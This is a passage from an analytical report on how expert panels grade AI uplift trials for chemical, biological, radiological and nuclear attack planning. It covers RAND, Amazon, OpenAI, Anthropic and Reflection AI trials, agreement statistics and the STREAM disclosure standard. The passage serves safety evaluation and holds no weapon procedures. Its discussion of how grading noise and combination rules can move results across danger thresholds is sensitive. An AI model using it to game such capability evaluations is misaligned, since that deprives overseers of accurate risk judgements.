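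Discussion can also make scores less accurate, because a critic can point to a specific flaw while a defender can often say only that the plan looks sound. RAND had the lowest scorer speak first, which may have strengthened this downward pull. It is unclear from the published figures whether the half-point fall happened because graders learned about real flaws or because the first speaker persuaded them too easily.

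The early experiments on Delphi do not favour discussion. Dalkey asked students to estimate known quantities, such as the number of telephones in Africa. In one experiment, ten graduate students in two groups of five answered 20 questions, half by discussion and half by anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaire answers were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion answers on seven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

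In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions alone, answered again after seeing a summary of the group's estimates, and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. The summary made the group's median more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four. The discussion improved the answers to nine questions and worsened the answers to eight. Dalkey also describes a study of economic forecasts. Face-to-face discussion worsened seven of nine forecasts by groups that had already used Delphi but improved six of nine by groups that had not.

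Dalkey concluded that discussion made group estimates worse more often than not, but called for more experiments. The results may not carry over to attack plans. One biologist on a panel may know for certain that a particular step would fail, whereas nobody in a group of students is likely to know how many telephones Africa had. Graders can also misread a long plan, a problem that doesn't arise with almanac questions.

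In these experiments, answers moved much closer together after people saw the group's estimates, but accuracy improved only slightly. Agreement after a Delphi round is therefore weak evidence that the graders are right. It also doesn't show how well they agreed on their own, because their final scores are no longer independent. The formula for the reliability of an averaged score assumes that graders' errors are independent, so applying it to scores given after discussion would overstate the panel's reliability.

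In Dalkey's data, questions whose first answers varied widely tended to have less accurate medians, though the correlation was weak for individual questions (0.26). The spread of graders' scores before discussion might similarly show which attack plans have the least reliable average scores. That information is lost if discussion brings the graders close to agreement and the researchers don't keep the initial scores.

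RAND researchers have also criticised the method. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Sackman called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended rigorous questionnaires instead. Khodyakov and colleagues still consider the method useful when expert opinion is the only evidence available. But they note that critics have found its results hard to replicate and sensitive to who sits on the panel, and that extra rounds can push people into a consensus they don't share.

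Researchers can use both independent scoring and discussion if they collect independent scores first, publish how closely these agree, and report the difference between arms before and after the meeting. This would have taken RAND little extra work, because its graders scored the plans separately before they met. If the scores of AI-assisted plans fell more than those of other plans during the discussion, that would be worth investigating.

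### The Amazon trial

Amazon and Nemesys Insights ran a much larger trial. Gupta and colleagues report on 527 participants with little or no scientific training, who wrote plans in one of four weapon categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. One group used only the internet, another also had a pre-release AI model, and a third wrote a plan with the internet on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Together they produced about 700 plans.

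Sixty-seven experts scored the plans, with two technical and two operational experts independently scoring each one. That makes at least 2,800 sets of scores, or about 40 per grader. No grader could score every plan, so differences in graders' severity did not automatically cancel out as they did in RAND's main comparison, where the same eight people scored all the plans. Gupta and colleagues do not explain how they divided the plans among the graders.

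Amazon kept the graders from knowing which plans had AI help. Participants wrote in the first person and followed a set structure, and staff removed phrases that revealed the use of a model, such as "the LLM told me". The plans then went through a quality check before grading. The revised plans posed a harder problem because each existed in two versions. A grader who scored both could probably have guessed which came second and therefore had AI help. If different graders scored them, a difference in how strictly they scored could look like an effect of the revision. Gupta and colleagues do not report whether the same grader scored both versions.

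An additional grader scored a plan when two experts differed by at least 3 points on the 11-point scales or by at least 30 percentage points on a probability. The new score was averaged with the others. Scores of 3 and 7, for example, average 5. A third score of 7 would raise the average to 5.7, and a third score of 3 would lower it to 4.3.

This approach keeps the scores independent and directs extra grading time to disputed plans, but it does not show why the experts disagreed. In the earlier example of the plan with a step that cannot work, an extra grader who also missed the flaw would only raise the average. Amazon's rule would also miss much of the disagreement where probabilities are low. One expert could give a plan a 1% chance and another a 25% chance, a 25-fold difference, without triggering a further score. The rule was therefore least likely to help with biological plans, which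 received many low estimates.

Gupta and colleagues do not report an agreement statistic or how often the experts differed enough to need an extra grader. Readers could have used that frequency to estimate the grading error. If the random part of each grader's scores had a standard deviation of one point, about 8% of pairs would differ by 3 points or more on a given scale. If it were two points, about 38% would.

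### Where Amazon's two panels disagreed

Amazon asked both kinds of expert to estimate the overall probabilities that the attacker would deliver the weapon and that the attack would cause mass casualties. The nuclear scenario involved only moving material, so it had no casualty estimate. For each category, Gupta and colleagues averaged the technical and operational experts' estimates separately across all AI-assisted plans, then compared the lower average with a threshold.

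The thresholds came from databases of past incidents. In 214 of 387 known chemical plots, for example, the plotters used a chemical agent, so the threshold for chemical delivery was 55%. The mean in the next table is the simple average of the two panels' figures.

| Category and outcome | Technical experts | Operational experts | Mean | Threshold | Which rules put it above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
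| Chemical delivery | 11% | 23% | 17% | 55% | None |
| Chemical mass casualties | 11% | 19% | 15% | 3% | Lower, mean and higher |
| Biological delivery | 7% | 25% | 16% | 26% | None |
| Biological mass casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% | 11.1% | 4% | Mean and higher |
| Radiological delivery | 23% | 25% | 24% | 7% | Lower, mean and higher |
| Radiological mass casualties | 21% | 21% | 21% | 2% | Lower, mean and higher |
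| Nuclear delivery | 8% | 14% | 11% | 17% | None |

Only one of the seven findings depends on the rule. Under Amazon's rule, the chance of mass casualties from the biological plans was below the threshold, but the mean, the higher figure or RAND's geometric mean (7.1%) would put it above. The finding changes if an average gives the operational experts' estimate more than about 8% of the weight.

Biological delivery also came close to changing. The operational experts' 25% was one point below the threshold. For the plans that participants had revised with the model, the operational experts' average was 29%, above the threshold, while the technical experts gave those plans 7%.

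A different rule would not have changed Amazon's overall verdict. Amazon counted a category as dangerous only if it met every criterion, including a material gain from AI compared with the internet alone, and the biological plans showed no such gain. Only the radiological category met every criterion, and it does so under any of the rules. The choice of rule does affect what the trial appears to show about biological weapons. Depending on the rule, a reader could conclude that the AI-assisted plans had a 1 in 40 or a 1 in 5 chance of causing mass casualties.

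The two panels disagreed about both how likely delivery was and how likely a delivered attack was to cause mass casualties. The technical experts' averages imply that about 37% of delivered biological attacks would cause mass casualties (2.6 divided by 7), against about 78% for the operational experts (19.6 divided by 25). These percentages are rough because they are ratios of averages. The panels' estimates of delivery differed by a factor of about 3.6, and their implied estimates of mass casualties given delivery differed by a factor of about 2.1. Multiplied together, these differences account for the 7.5-fold gap in their mass-casualty estimates.

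The operational experts may have assumed the science would work and judged the rest. Amazon asked both panels to judge the plan as a whole, but the published excerpts from its instructions contain no guidance on judging the parts outside a grader's expertise. A terrorism specialist who finds no mistakes in a section on biology may lack the knowledge to spot them.

Two panels can also give similar average scores while disagreeing about which way of using the model produced better plans. For radiological delivery, the panels' averages were 23% and 25%. But the technical experts gave plans written with the model from the start 28% and revised plans 17%, while the operational experts gave them 21% and 28% respectively.

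### The lower figure, the mean or the higher figure

The best argument for the lower figure is that an attack fails if any essential part of it fails. If technical experts correctly see that the science won't work, the plan will fail however good its logistics are, and averaging in an optimistic estimate from someone who cannot judge the science makes the combined estimate less accurate. On this view the lower figure may even be too high. If each panel had actually estimated the chance that its own part would work, the chance that both parts work would be roughly the product of the two estimates, which is 0.5% for biological mass casualties.

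The historical record on biological weapons gives some support to the technical experts' estimated success rate of 2.6% over the operational experts' 19.6%. None of the 89 past plots that Amazon counted caused 100 or more casualties. If those plots were comparable attempts, a success rate above about 3.3% would be hard to reconcile with the record. The comparison is loose, because Amazon's participants had a scenario, a budget and a completed plan, which many real plotters lacked.

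Both panels gave probabilities well above the historical record in the other two categories with casualty estimates. Chemical plots caused 100 or more casualties in about 3% of cases, but the panels gave the AI-assisted plans an 11% and a 19% chance of doing so. For radiological plots the record is zero out of 42, and both panels gave 21%. Either the participants' plans were much better than those of real plotters, or the graders were too generous. Gupta and colleagues report these probabilities only for AI-assisted plans, so it is unclear whether the graders would have put the internet-only plans above the thresholds too.

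The thresholds are also uncertain. No past biological plot had caused 100 casualties, so Gupta and colleagues based their 4% threshold on the four plots that caused at least 10. A threshold based on a single plot out of 89 would be about 1%, which the technical experts' 2.6% would have exceeded.

The lower figure is biased downwards when estimates are noisy. If two panels are equally good and their averages each have a random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the lower of the two will fall about 1.1 points below the truth on average, which is a large error next to a 4% threshold. The bias grows with every additional panel, so a company that consulted more panels would be less likely to exceed its threshold. The higher figure is biased upwards, so more panels would mean more false alarms.

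Using the lower of the two panels' figures can also make one panel's estimates irrelevant. In Amazon's results, the technical experts gave the lower figure six times out of seven and tied once, so the 32 operational experts' estimates of overall success had no effect on any finding. Their scores could still affect Amazon's separate test for uplift, which a gain on either panel's measures could satisfy.

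A safety team may care more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm. Anthropic followed that reasoning when it added protections because it could not rule out the risk, and a company that did the same here would use the higher figure. But using the higher figure lets the more easily impressed panel decide, and for a plan's weakest part that may be the panel that understands it least. I expect the mean to be a reasonable compromise only when both panels are judging the same thing with similar skill, which they probably weren't for the biological plans.

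The rule makes some difference to RAND's result too. The table applies four rules to its published team scores for biological and operational feasibility.

| Rule for combining the two scores | Internet only | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower score | 2.94 | 2.94 | 0.00 |
| Geometric mean (RAND's choice) | 3.52 | 3.30 | −0.22 |
| Mean | 3.59 | 3.38 | −0.22 |
| Higher score | 4.25 | 3.81 | −0.44 |

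The result is not evidence of uplift under any of the rules, and none of the differences is close to statistical significance. The gap grows under the higher score because the internet-only teams did best in biology.

Here the rule was applied to each plan separately, while Amazon applied its rule to averages over all the plans in a category, and the two methods can give different answers. Suppose the technical experts give one plan a 40% chance and another 0%, and the operational experts give them 0% and 40%. Each panel's average is 20%, so Amazon's method gives 20%. Taking the lower figure for each plan gives 0%, because each plan got 0% from one of the panels. Averaging first can therefore make Amazon's rule less strict than it sounds.

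An average score can hide both dangerous and hopeless plans. An average of 2.6% could mean that every plan had a 2.6% chance, or that one plan in ten had a 26% chance and the rest had none. Safety teams would care about the difference, and reporting the distribution of plan scores would show it.

Amazon would have less need for a rule if it asked technical experts for the chance that the science works, and operational experts for the chance that the logistics work if the science does. Each panel would judge only what it knows, and multiplying their answers would give the chance that the whole plan works. If the technical experts said 10% and the operational experts 50%, the plan would have a 5% chance. Errors in the two estimates would still multiply, and some steps, such as handling a dangerous material safely during transport, belong to both fields. But a wide gap between the panels would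 reflect the plan's strengths and weaknesses, and readers would not have to guess what each panel had assumed about the other's half.

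## How AI companies' own trials are graded

RAND and Amazon described their panels in some detail, but AI companies usually publish less about the graders in their pre-release trials, and many run no such trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a table called *Human uplift trials* that listed a trial at Anthropic and none at DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. The table leaves out OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, probably because that tested an older model.

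To judge how far to trust a trial's scores, a reader needs to know how many graders there were, whom they worked for, whether they knew which plans had AI help, and how closely they agreed. At least one of these details is missing for every company trial below.

### OpenAI's confirmed scores

Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that also supplied two of RAND's graders, wrote the tasks and rubrics for OpenAI's 2024 trial. One of its experts, who had a doctorate in virology and more than ten years' experience assessing threats, scored the answers. A second outside expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI checked them again with an autograder, an AI model that scores answers. Neither expert could see which answers had AI help.

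With 100 participants and five tasks, the first expert had about 500 answers to score for accuracy, completeness and innovation. When one person scores every answer, their overall severity affects both arms equally, but their opinions about particular techniques may still skew the comparison. If the expert distrusted a technique that GPT-4 often recommended, the AI-assisted answers would have lost more points, and the trial would have understated uplift.

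The second expert's check can't show how reliable the first expert was. Kappa, alpha and the ICC all compare scores that graders gave separately, but a confirmed score is one expert's score with another's approval. An expert asked to confirm a 6 may accept it even if they would have given a 5 or a 7 on their own.

Suppose each expert's own score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, and the second expert objects only if their scores would differ by at least two points. The second expert would confirm about 84% of the scores, regardless of how much the answers varied in quality. The ICC would be 0.80 if answer quality had a standard deviation of two points, but 0.50 if it had a standard deviation of one point.

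OpenAI could have published how often the second expert or the autograder led to a changed score, which would have given a minimum for how much the graders disagreed. A better check would have been to have the second expert score 50 or 100 answers without seeing the first expert's scores.

This gap makes the trial's modest gains harder to interpret. OpenAI acknowledged that a trial with 100 people could detect only very large effects. Unreliable scores would have made smaller effects even harder to detect, but nobody outside the company can calculate how much harder. OpenAI also listed its different rubric as one possible reason it saw a small gain when RAND saw none. To test that explanation, someone would have to score the same answers with both rubrics.

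### Anthropic's 2025 trial

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Anthropic's account doesn't include how many graders there were, whether more than one person read each plan, or whether the graders knew which group had written it.

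| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1.00 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided in advance that a multiple of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and a multiple of 5 or more would add significant risk. It judged the result of 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger, which was partly why it released Opus 4 with stronger protections.

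A harsher panel that scored every plan four points lower out of 100 would have raised the ratio to 2.81, over the 2.8 line. A panel that scored every plan four points higher would have lowered it to 2.31. Anthropic would probably have made the same decision with either of these results as it did with the actual one, because it treated a near miss as a reason for caution. A company that applied the line strictly would have decided differently depending on which panel it hired.

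The trial could not have reached the upper line, a multiple of 5, however much the model helped. The internet-only group averaged 25%, so even perfect scores for everybody with AI would have given a multiple of only 4. Reaching 5 would have required an internet-only average of 20% or less, which depends partly on how harshly the graders scored people without AI. The margins in the table are also wide, and at their extremes the multiple for Opus 4 could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3.

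Deloitte had changed its rubric since the previous round of testing, so Anthropic reported the result for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the new rubric, which gave a multiple of 1.53. This was good practice, because otherwise readers could mistake a change of rubric for a change in the models. A change of graders can mislead readers in the same way unless the new graders also score some of the old plans. Anthropic did not report whether the same people graded both rounds.

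Deloitte was independent of Anthropic in that it was a separate firm. But its staff also spent three days probing the models for dangerous abilities and wrote the 33 questions for a test of weapons knowledge. If people at Deloitte shared a mistaken view about which step of the process is hardest, that mistake could have affected all three pieces of evidence.

In Anthropic's knowledge test, outside experts scored the models' answers by hand. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of the 33 questions, one fewer than the previous two models. Anthropic wrote that the test had "low scoring reliability due to human grading" but did not give a figure. This mattered little to the conclusion, because the level of concern was 27 questions and the graders would have had to wrongly score ten questions against Opus 4 to change the result. Anthropic gave no such warning about the acquisition trial, which human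 experts also graded and where a small change in the scores would have mattered more.

### Anthropic's 2026 trials

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two more trials. In the first, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult laboratory procedure. Six had only the internet, 10 had Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols without a human participant. The main measure was how many of 18 possible fatal errors each protocol contained.

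Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 fatal errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. These averages don't measure how much either model helped beyond internet access alone, although Anthropic also reported that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group.

In an earlier trial, people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 fatal errors, fewer than people using Opus 4.6. Anthropic suggested that different conditions might explain some of the differences, since the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Harsher graders in the later trial could also explain the gap. Anthropic doesn't say who graded either trial or how many graders there were, so readers can't tell how much of the one-point difference came from the models.

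Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the Mythos Preview group had averaged fewer than 1.8 fatal errors. Such a result would require accurate grading as well as a capable model. If graders gave the wrong verdict on a random 10% of the 18 items, they would find an average of 1.8 fatal errors in a flawless protocol, so even a group that wrote only flawless protocols would not clearly score below the threshold.

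With the same error rate, an average of 4.3 recorded errors would mean about 3.1 real ones, so Anthropic's conclusion that the group fell short still holds. Graders may be more likely to miss a fatal error than to imagine one, in which case the protocols were worse than they looked. But as the models improve, the trial's result will depend more on the graders' error rate, which Anthropic has not published.

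In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to write a plan for a catastrophic attack. Several outside experts evaluated the plans independently of one another. If each plan had more than one grader, Anthropic had the data to calculate an agreement statistic, but it did not include one in its account of the trial.

One plan would have been enough for a notable result if the graders had judged it both substantially improved by the model and likely to work, and if the results had stood out from those of earlier models. Anthropic did not explain how it would have combined the graders' verdicts if they disagreed about a plan. If three graders each independently had a 50% chance of passing a borderline plan, all three would pass it 12.5% of the time, at least two 50% of the time, and at least one 87.5% of the time. The choice among these thresholds didn't matter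 here, because Anthropic reported that no plan met the standard and that even the best ones had technical gaps.

The judgement about improvement was probably the harder one, because Anthropic described no internet-only group with which graders could compare the plans.

### Experts who rate their own sessions

Anthropic also relies on red-teamers, experts who work with a model to see how dangerous it could be and then rate its help from 0 to 4. More than a dozen took part for Mythos Preview. Their ratings matter most for Anthropic's second weapons threshold, which concerns help with creating new weapons that could be far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic looks for a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, with a minimum of three.

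The result under this rule depends on which experts a company invites. If exactly a third of all qualified experts would give a model a 4, a panel of 12 would include at least the required four only about 61% of the time. So far this has not mattered, because no expert gave Mythos Preview a 4, and Anthropic reported the same for its later model Mythos 5.1. Two chemists did give Mythos 5.1 a 3, rating it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist.

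Nobody could calculate how well the red-teamers agreed, even with access to every rating, because each of them rated a different session. Anthropic could solve this by asking all the experts to rate the same few transcripts as well as their own sessions.

A rater's own knowledge probably has a large effect on their scores. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helped most where they knew least, and one warned that people may be worse at noticing errors outside their field. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them forward. Experts may therefore rate a model too highly outside their specialty, and averaging scores across a mixed panel will hide this.

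Comparisons between models are more informative when the same expert grades both, because the expert's strictness affects both scores equally. Two experts who had tested both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview gave the newer model higher feasibility scores on the same scenario, and biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer one the same or lower. Experts who know which model is newer may still be influenced by their expectations.

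In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, five teams wrote research plans for a defensive problem in agriculture, and the same graders scored every team. Two teams had specialists in the field, and three had biologists from other areas. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Anthropic and its partner in the exercise, Frontier Design Group, concluded that AI had largely made up for the other teams' lack of expertise in the field.

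Another explanation is that the scores were too noisy to reveal a difference. Two specialist teams can be placed among five ranks in only ten ways, so they would take the top two places by luck one time in ten. Even that result would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A figure for agreement among the graders would have helped choose between the two explanations, because if they had ranked the teams in nearly the same order, noise in the grading would be a less likely reason for the small gap.

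### The newest rulings

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's results from a later exercise with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Participants had 16 hours, or two working days. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5.

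These estimates are guesses about work that nobody did. If different graders judged the two models, some of the increase from 8.4 to 15 days could come from differences in how fast the graders think scientists work. The feasibility scores are more reassuring, since graders would have to be far too harsh to give a 3 to a report that deserves an 8. But when all the scores are low, they are little evidence of whether the graders could tell a better report from a worse one.

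Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the second biological threshold but asked what higher number would have triggered it, and called such rulings "a function of vibes". *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the previous models, makes a similar complaint, arguing that companies have to rely more on expert opinion because models keep reaching the top scores on formal tests. Anthropic itself called its ruling on Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, "a much less clear judgment" than its earlier ones.

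Some rulings also build on earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explains that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the second threshold. Relying on the earlier ruling is reasonable for one step, but if the experts had underrated Mythos 5.1, the ruling on Opus 5.5 would be wrong for the same reason. A long series of modest improvements could also add up to a large one that no panel had judged directly.

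### A single grader for Beam

Reflection AI used only one expert in its trial of Beam, so it could not measure agreement between experts. The result depended mostly on the one protocol that scored 56. If a second expert had given that protocol zero and matched the other 19 scores, the two would have agreed exactly on 95% of the protocols, but the intraclass correlation (ICC) would have been about 0.04. If the second expert had also given it 56, the ICC would have been 1.00.

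Rescoring only the surprising protocol would have been unfair. Companies tend to recheck results that look odd, and an unusually high score will on average drop when a second expert rescores it, even if the first expert made no identifiable mistake. The second expert should therefore score all 20 protocols, including those that scored zero, because the first expert may have missed something in them.

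Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. If the trial missed a danger, Reflection AI could not recall the copies or add filters to them. A second grader is therefore more valuable for Beam than for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, where the developer can still change the safeguards.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what AI companies should publish about their tests for chemical and biological dangers, after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could meet it by thoroughly describing a bad test.

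When people grade the answers, STREAM requires a company to describe the graders and the grading process and to state how closely the graders agreed. The company should also explain how it created the grading criteria and checked their quality. If an AI model does the grading, the company should state whether it compared the model's scores with those of people or other autograders.

McCaslin and colleagues designed the standard for benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for a model) and offered only preliminary guidance on trials with human participants. But the three requirements for graders fit those trials just as well. The table shows what the companies disclosed about each requirement.

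| Trial | Graders | Grading process | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | One specialist, with qualifications, and a second expert | Blinded scoring, confirmation, autograder check | Not given |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Deloitte, number not given | Detailed rubric | Not given |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview protocols | Not described | 96-point rubric with 18 fatal errors | Not given |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview plans | Several outside experts | Independent evaluation | Not given |
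| Reflection AI, Beam | One expert | Formula for the score | Impossible with one grader |

OpenAI's early 2024 trial is the oldest of the five but has the fullest description of its graders. The last column has no figures, and Amazon did not publish one for its much larger trial either. McCaslin and colleagues write that Anthropic's 2025 trial could provide valuable information but may be worth less if outsiders cannot examine its methods.

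STREAM also asks companies to describe notable disagreements about what their results mean and to state how much time they had to interpret the results before release. Readers of Anthropic's recent rulings would learn more from a report that staff or outside experts disagreed about the second threshold, or that they had two days to decide, than from a median rating.

The standard can also serve as a rubric for scoring companies' reports, as McCaslin and colleagues show with an invented report. People scoring real reports might disagree about whether a phrase such as "a detailed rubric" counts as a description of the grading process.

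### Why companies publish so little

Secrecy is the reason companies give most clearly. OpenAI withheld its tasks and rubrics because they could spread dangerous information. That decision is hard to fault, because a rubric for an attack plan is in effect a list of what a good plan contains. Anthropic also withholds some details of its biological tests from the public, but shares its full assessment with the outside organisations that test its models.

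OpenAI said that cost, time and information hazards limited the size of its trial. Qualified graders are also scarce, and McCaslin and colleagues note that companies usually write these reports on tight commercial schedules.

Secrecy does not justify most of the omissions. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that a trial had three graders, that they did not know which plans had AI help, or that their ICC was 0.55. A company might have good reason to hide which steps the graders disagreed about, since that could show where a plan is hardest to judge, but it could still publish the overall ICC.

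Cost is a weaker objection to adding a second grader than to adding participants. The three human groups in the Mythos Preview protocol trial together spent up to 448 hours writing. If an expert needs two hours to grade a protocol, a second independent score for all 33 protocols, including the five the model wrote alone, would take 66 hours, about 15% of the writing time. An expert's hour probably costs more than a participant's, and the right expert may not be available. In that case, a company could have a random third of the protocols scored twice and report a less precise figure.

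When details really are dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the report. Anthropic shares details with outside testers, but this meets only the first part of the recommendation, because the public also needs to know what the testers thought of the grading.

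A third party could go further and have its own experts score a random sample of the plans without seeing the company's scores. The company could then publish how well the two sets of scores matched while keeping the rubric and plans secret. But the third party would probably have to recruit from the same small group of specialists, who may have worked for the same consultancies, so the two panels could agree closely and still make the same mistakes.

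## Measured agreement among experts and the wording of rubrics

None of the uplift trials described so far has a published agreement statistic. The best evidence on how closely specialists agree comes from neighbouring fields, where researchers had several experts score the same AI-related text. Single-grader intraclass correlations in these studies range from below zero to 0.76. Some of that range reflects how varied the texts were, and some probably comes from rubrics that two careful experts could read differently.

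### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues, cited earlier for their single-grader ICC of 0.27, had a fair chance to agree. All were certified specialists, and they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and practising on sample answers. Each then rated the same 360 answers, which four AI models had written in reply to invented messages about mental health. They scored each answer on eight factors from 1 to 5, with a written description of each score.

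The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight factors. The single-grader ICC ranged from 0.30 for active listening down to 0.09 for boundaries, the factor for how clearly an answer explained the limits of an AI. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which means the psychiatrists agreed less than they would have by chance.

In Jafari and colleagues' study, experts agreed poorly on every subject and somewhat less on dangerous ones. This is a milder result than the paper's claim that disagreement was worst on the most safety-critical answers. Ratings differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.60 points when an answer risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.46 points when it concerned ADHD, a statistically significant difference. But the average was also 0.60 for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, and disagreement was only slightly higher for severe cases (0.55)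 than for mild ones (0.51).

Much of the disagreement was in one direction. On boundaries, one psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, C said an answer earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

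Adjusting for C's severity would not have solved this. C gave almost every answer the same score, so C's ratings contain almost no information about which answers were better. If A scores three answers 3, 4 and 5 and C gives each of them a 2, the averages are 2.5, 3 and 3.5, which keep A's ranking but halve the gaps between answers.

Jafari and colleagues trace the disagreement to different schools of practice. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, Expert B whether it would lead the person to seek help, and Expert C whether it suited people from different cultures. The researchers doubt that more discussion would have helped, because one expert would have had to give up a defensible position.

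The boundaries scores may have a simpler cause, however. The two psychiatrists disagreed about whether an answer must state its limits outright. One more sentence in the rubric could have settled how to score this without changing either expert's view of good care, but the scores would then depend on which rule the rubric's writer chose.

The harm ratings may have had a wording problem too. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor, but they interpret C's high harm ratings (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood) as more harm. If 5 meant best, C considered the answers nearly harmless, which does not fit their description of a psychiatrist who was strict throughout. If the graders were also unsure which end of the scale meant more harm, some of their disagreement came from that confusion.

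### Research plans, poems and security rules

Long technical plans can be harder still to score consistently. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, had AI models write plans for predicting which lung cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. Twelve of the 21 plans came from AI agents that could use a package of research instructions from the authors' own company, and nine came from models without it. Two experts scored every plan from 1 to 7 without knowing which group it came from. The ICC for overall quality was −0.15 for a single expert's score and −0.36 for the average of the two.

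An estimated share of variation can be negative, even though the true share cannot. This happens when two graders' scores for the same plan differ more than the plans' average scores differ from each other. Averaging the two graders' scores does not help, since the Spearman–Brown formula turns −0.15 into −0.35, close to the published figure. With 21 plans, the estimate of −0.15 is also very imprecise. Its rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to +0.3, so these experts may have agreed about as well as the psychiatrists did.

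The two experts' scores differed by 0.67 points on average, while the plans written with the package scored only 0.39 points higher than the others. Yao and colleagues take this as a reason for caution. The main weakness, though, was the small number of plans, because a much larger study could detect a gap of 0.39 points despite the disagreement.

Yao and colleagues also recruited reviewers with a biomedical background but no special expertise in the task. For one model, Kimi K2.6, these reviewers scored the plans written with the package 1.68 points higher than the plan written without it, while the experts saw no difference. This is weak evidence because it involves only three plans, but it is consistent with the concern that Amazon's operational experts may have found a plan's science convincing because they could not check it.

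Two graders of poetry interpretations agreed much more closely. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 400 people to interpret three poems with or without AI-written interpretations to read. Both graders had English degrees and trained in two-hour sessions on answers from a pilot study. They then independently scored the work of 70 participants, drawn equally from the three arms. Their ICC was 0.76 for the quality of interpretation and writing, scored from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

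The graders also agreed 85.4% of the time on whether a participant had correctly identified a feature of a poem. That figure is hard to interpret without kappa. If each grader marked half the answers correct, kappa would be 0.71, but if each marked 85% of them correct, it would be only 0.43.

Training probably helped the poetry graders agree, but the psychiatrists had some training too. Another likely reason is that the poetry answers varied more, which raises the intraclass correlation (ICC). Zhi and colleagues recruited members of the public, and access to AI raised scores for interpretation by 0.6 to 0.9 points, which spread the answers out further. The psychiatrists read fluent answers from four capable models, and those answers probably differed less in quality.

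Graders may also agree more when they only compare two items. In *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task* (2026), three security experts judged 270 pairs of detection rules, which tell monitoring software what to flag as suspicious, without knowing which method had produced each rule. Any two experts agreed on 81% to 85% of the judgements, with a kappa between 0.69 and 0.75. A harsh grader and a lenient one can easily choose the same winner, so differences in severity matter much less. An uplift study could use this approach to compare AI-assisted plans with internet-only ones, but the comparison would not show whether either plan was dangerous.

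The same panel's agreement can look high or low depending on the statistic. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three biomedical experts answered multiple-choice questions about research papers. At least two of them agreed on 310 of 336 answers (92%), but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34. The 92% is less impressive than it sounds because two of three people often match by chance. If three people choose at random among four options, at least two will match 62.5% of the time, and with only two options at least two will always match.

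| Study | What the experts judged | Experts | Type of judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 360 AI answers on mental health | 3 | Score from 1 to 5 | ICC 0.27 |
| Yao and colleagues | 21 AI-written research plans | 2 | Score from 1 to 7 | ICC −0.15 |
| Zhi and colleagues | Poem interpretations by 70 people | 2 | Score from 1 to 5 | ICC 0.76 |
| *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task* | 270 pairs of security rules | 3 | Comparison of two rules | Kappa 0.69–0.75 |
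| *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* | 336 questions about papers | 3 | Multiple choice | Alpha 0.34 |

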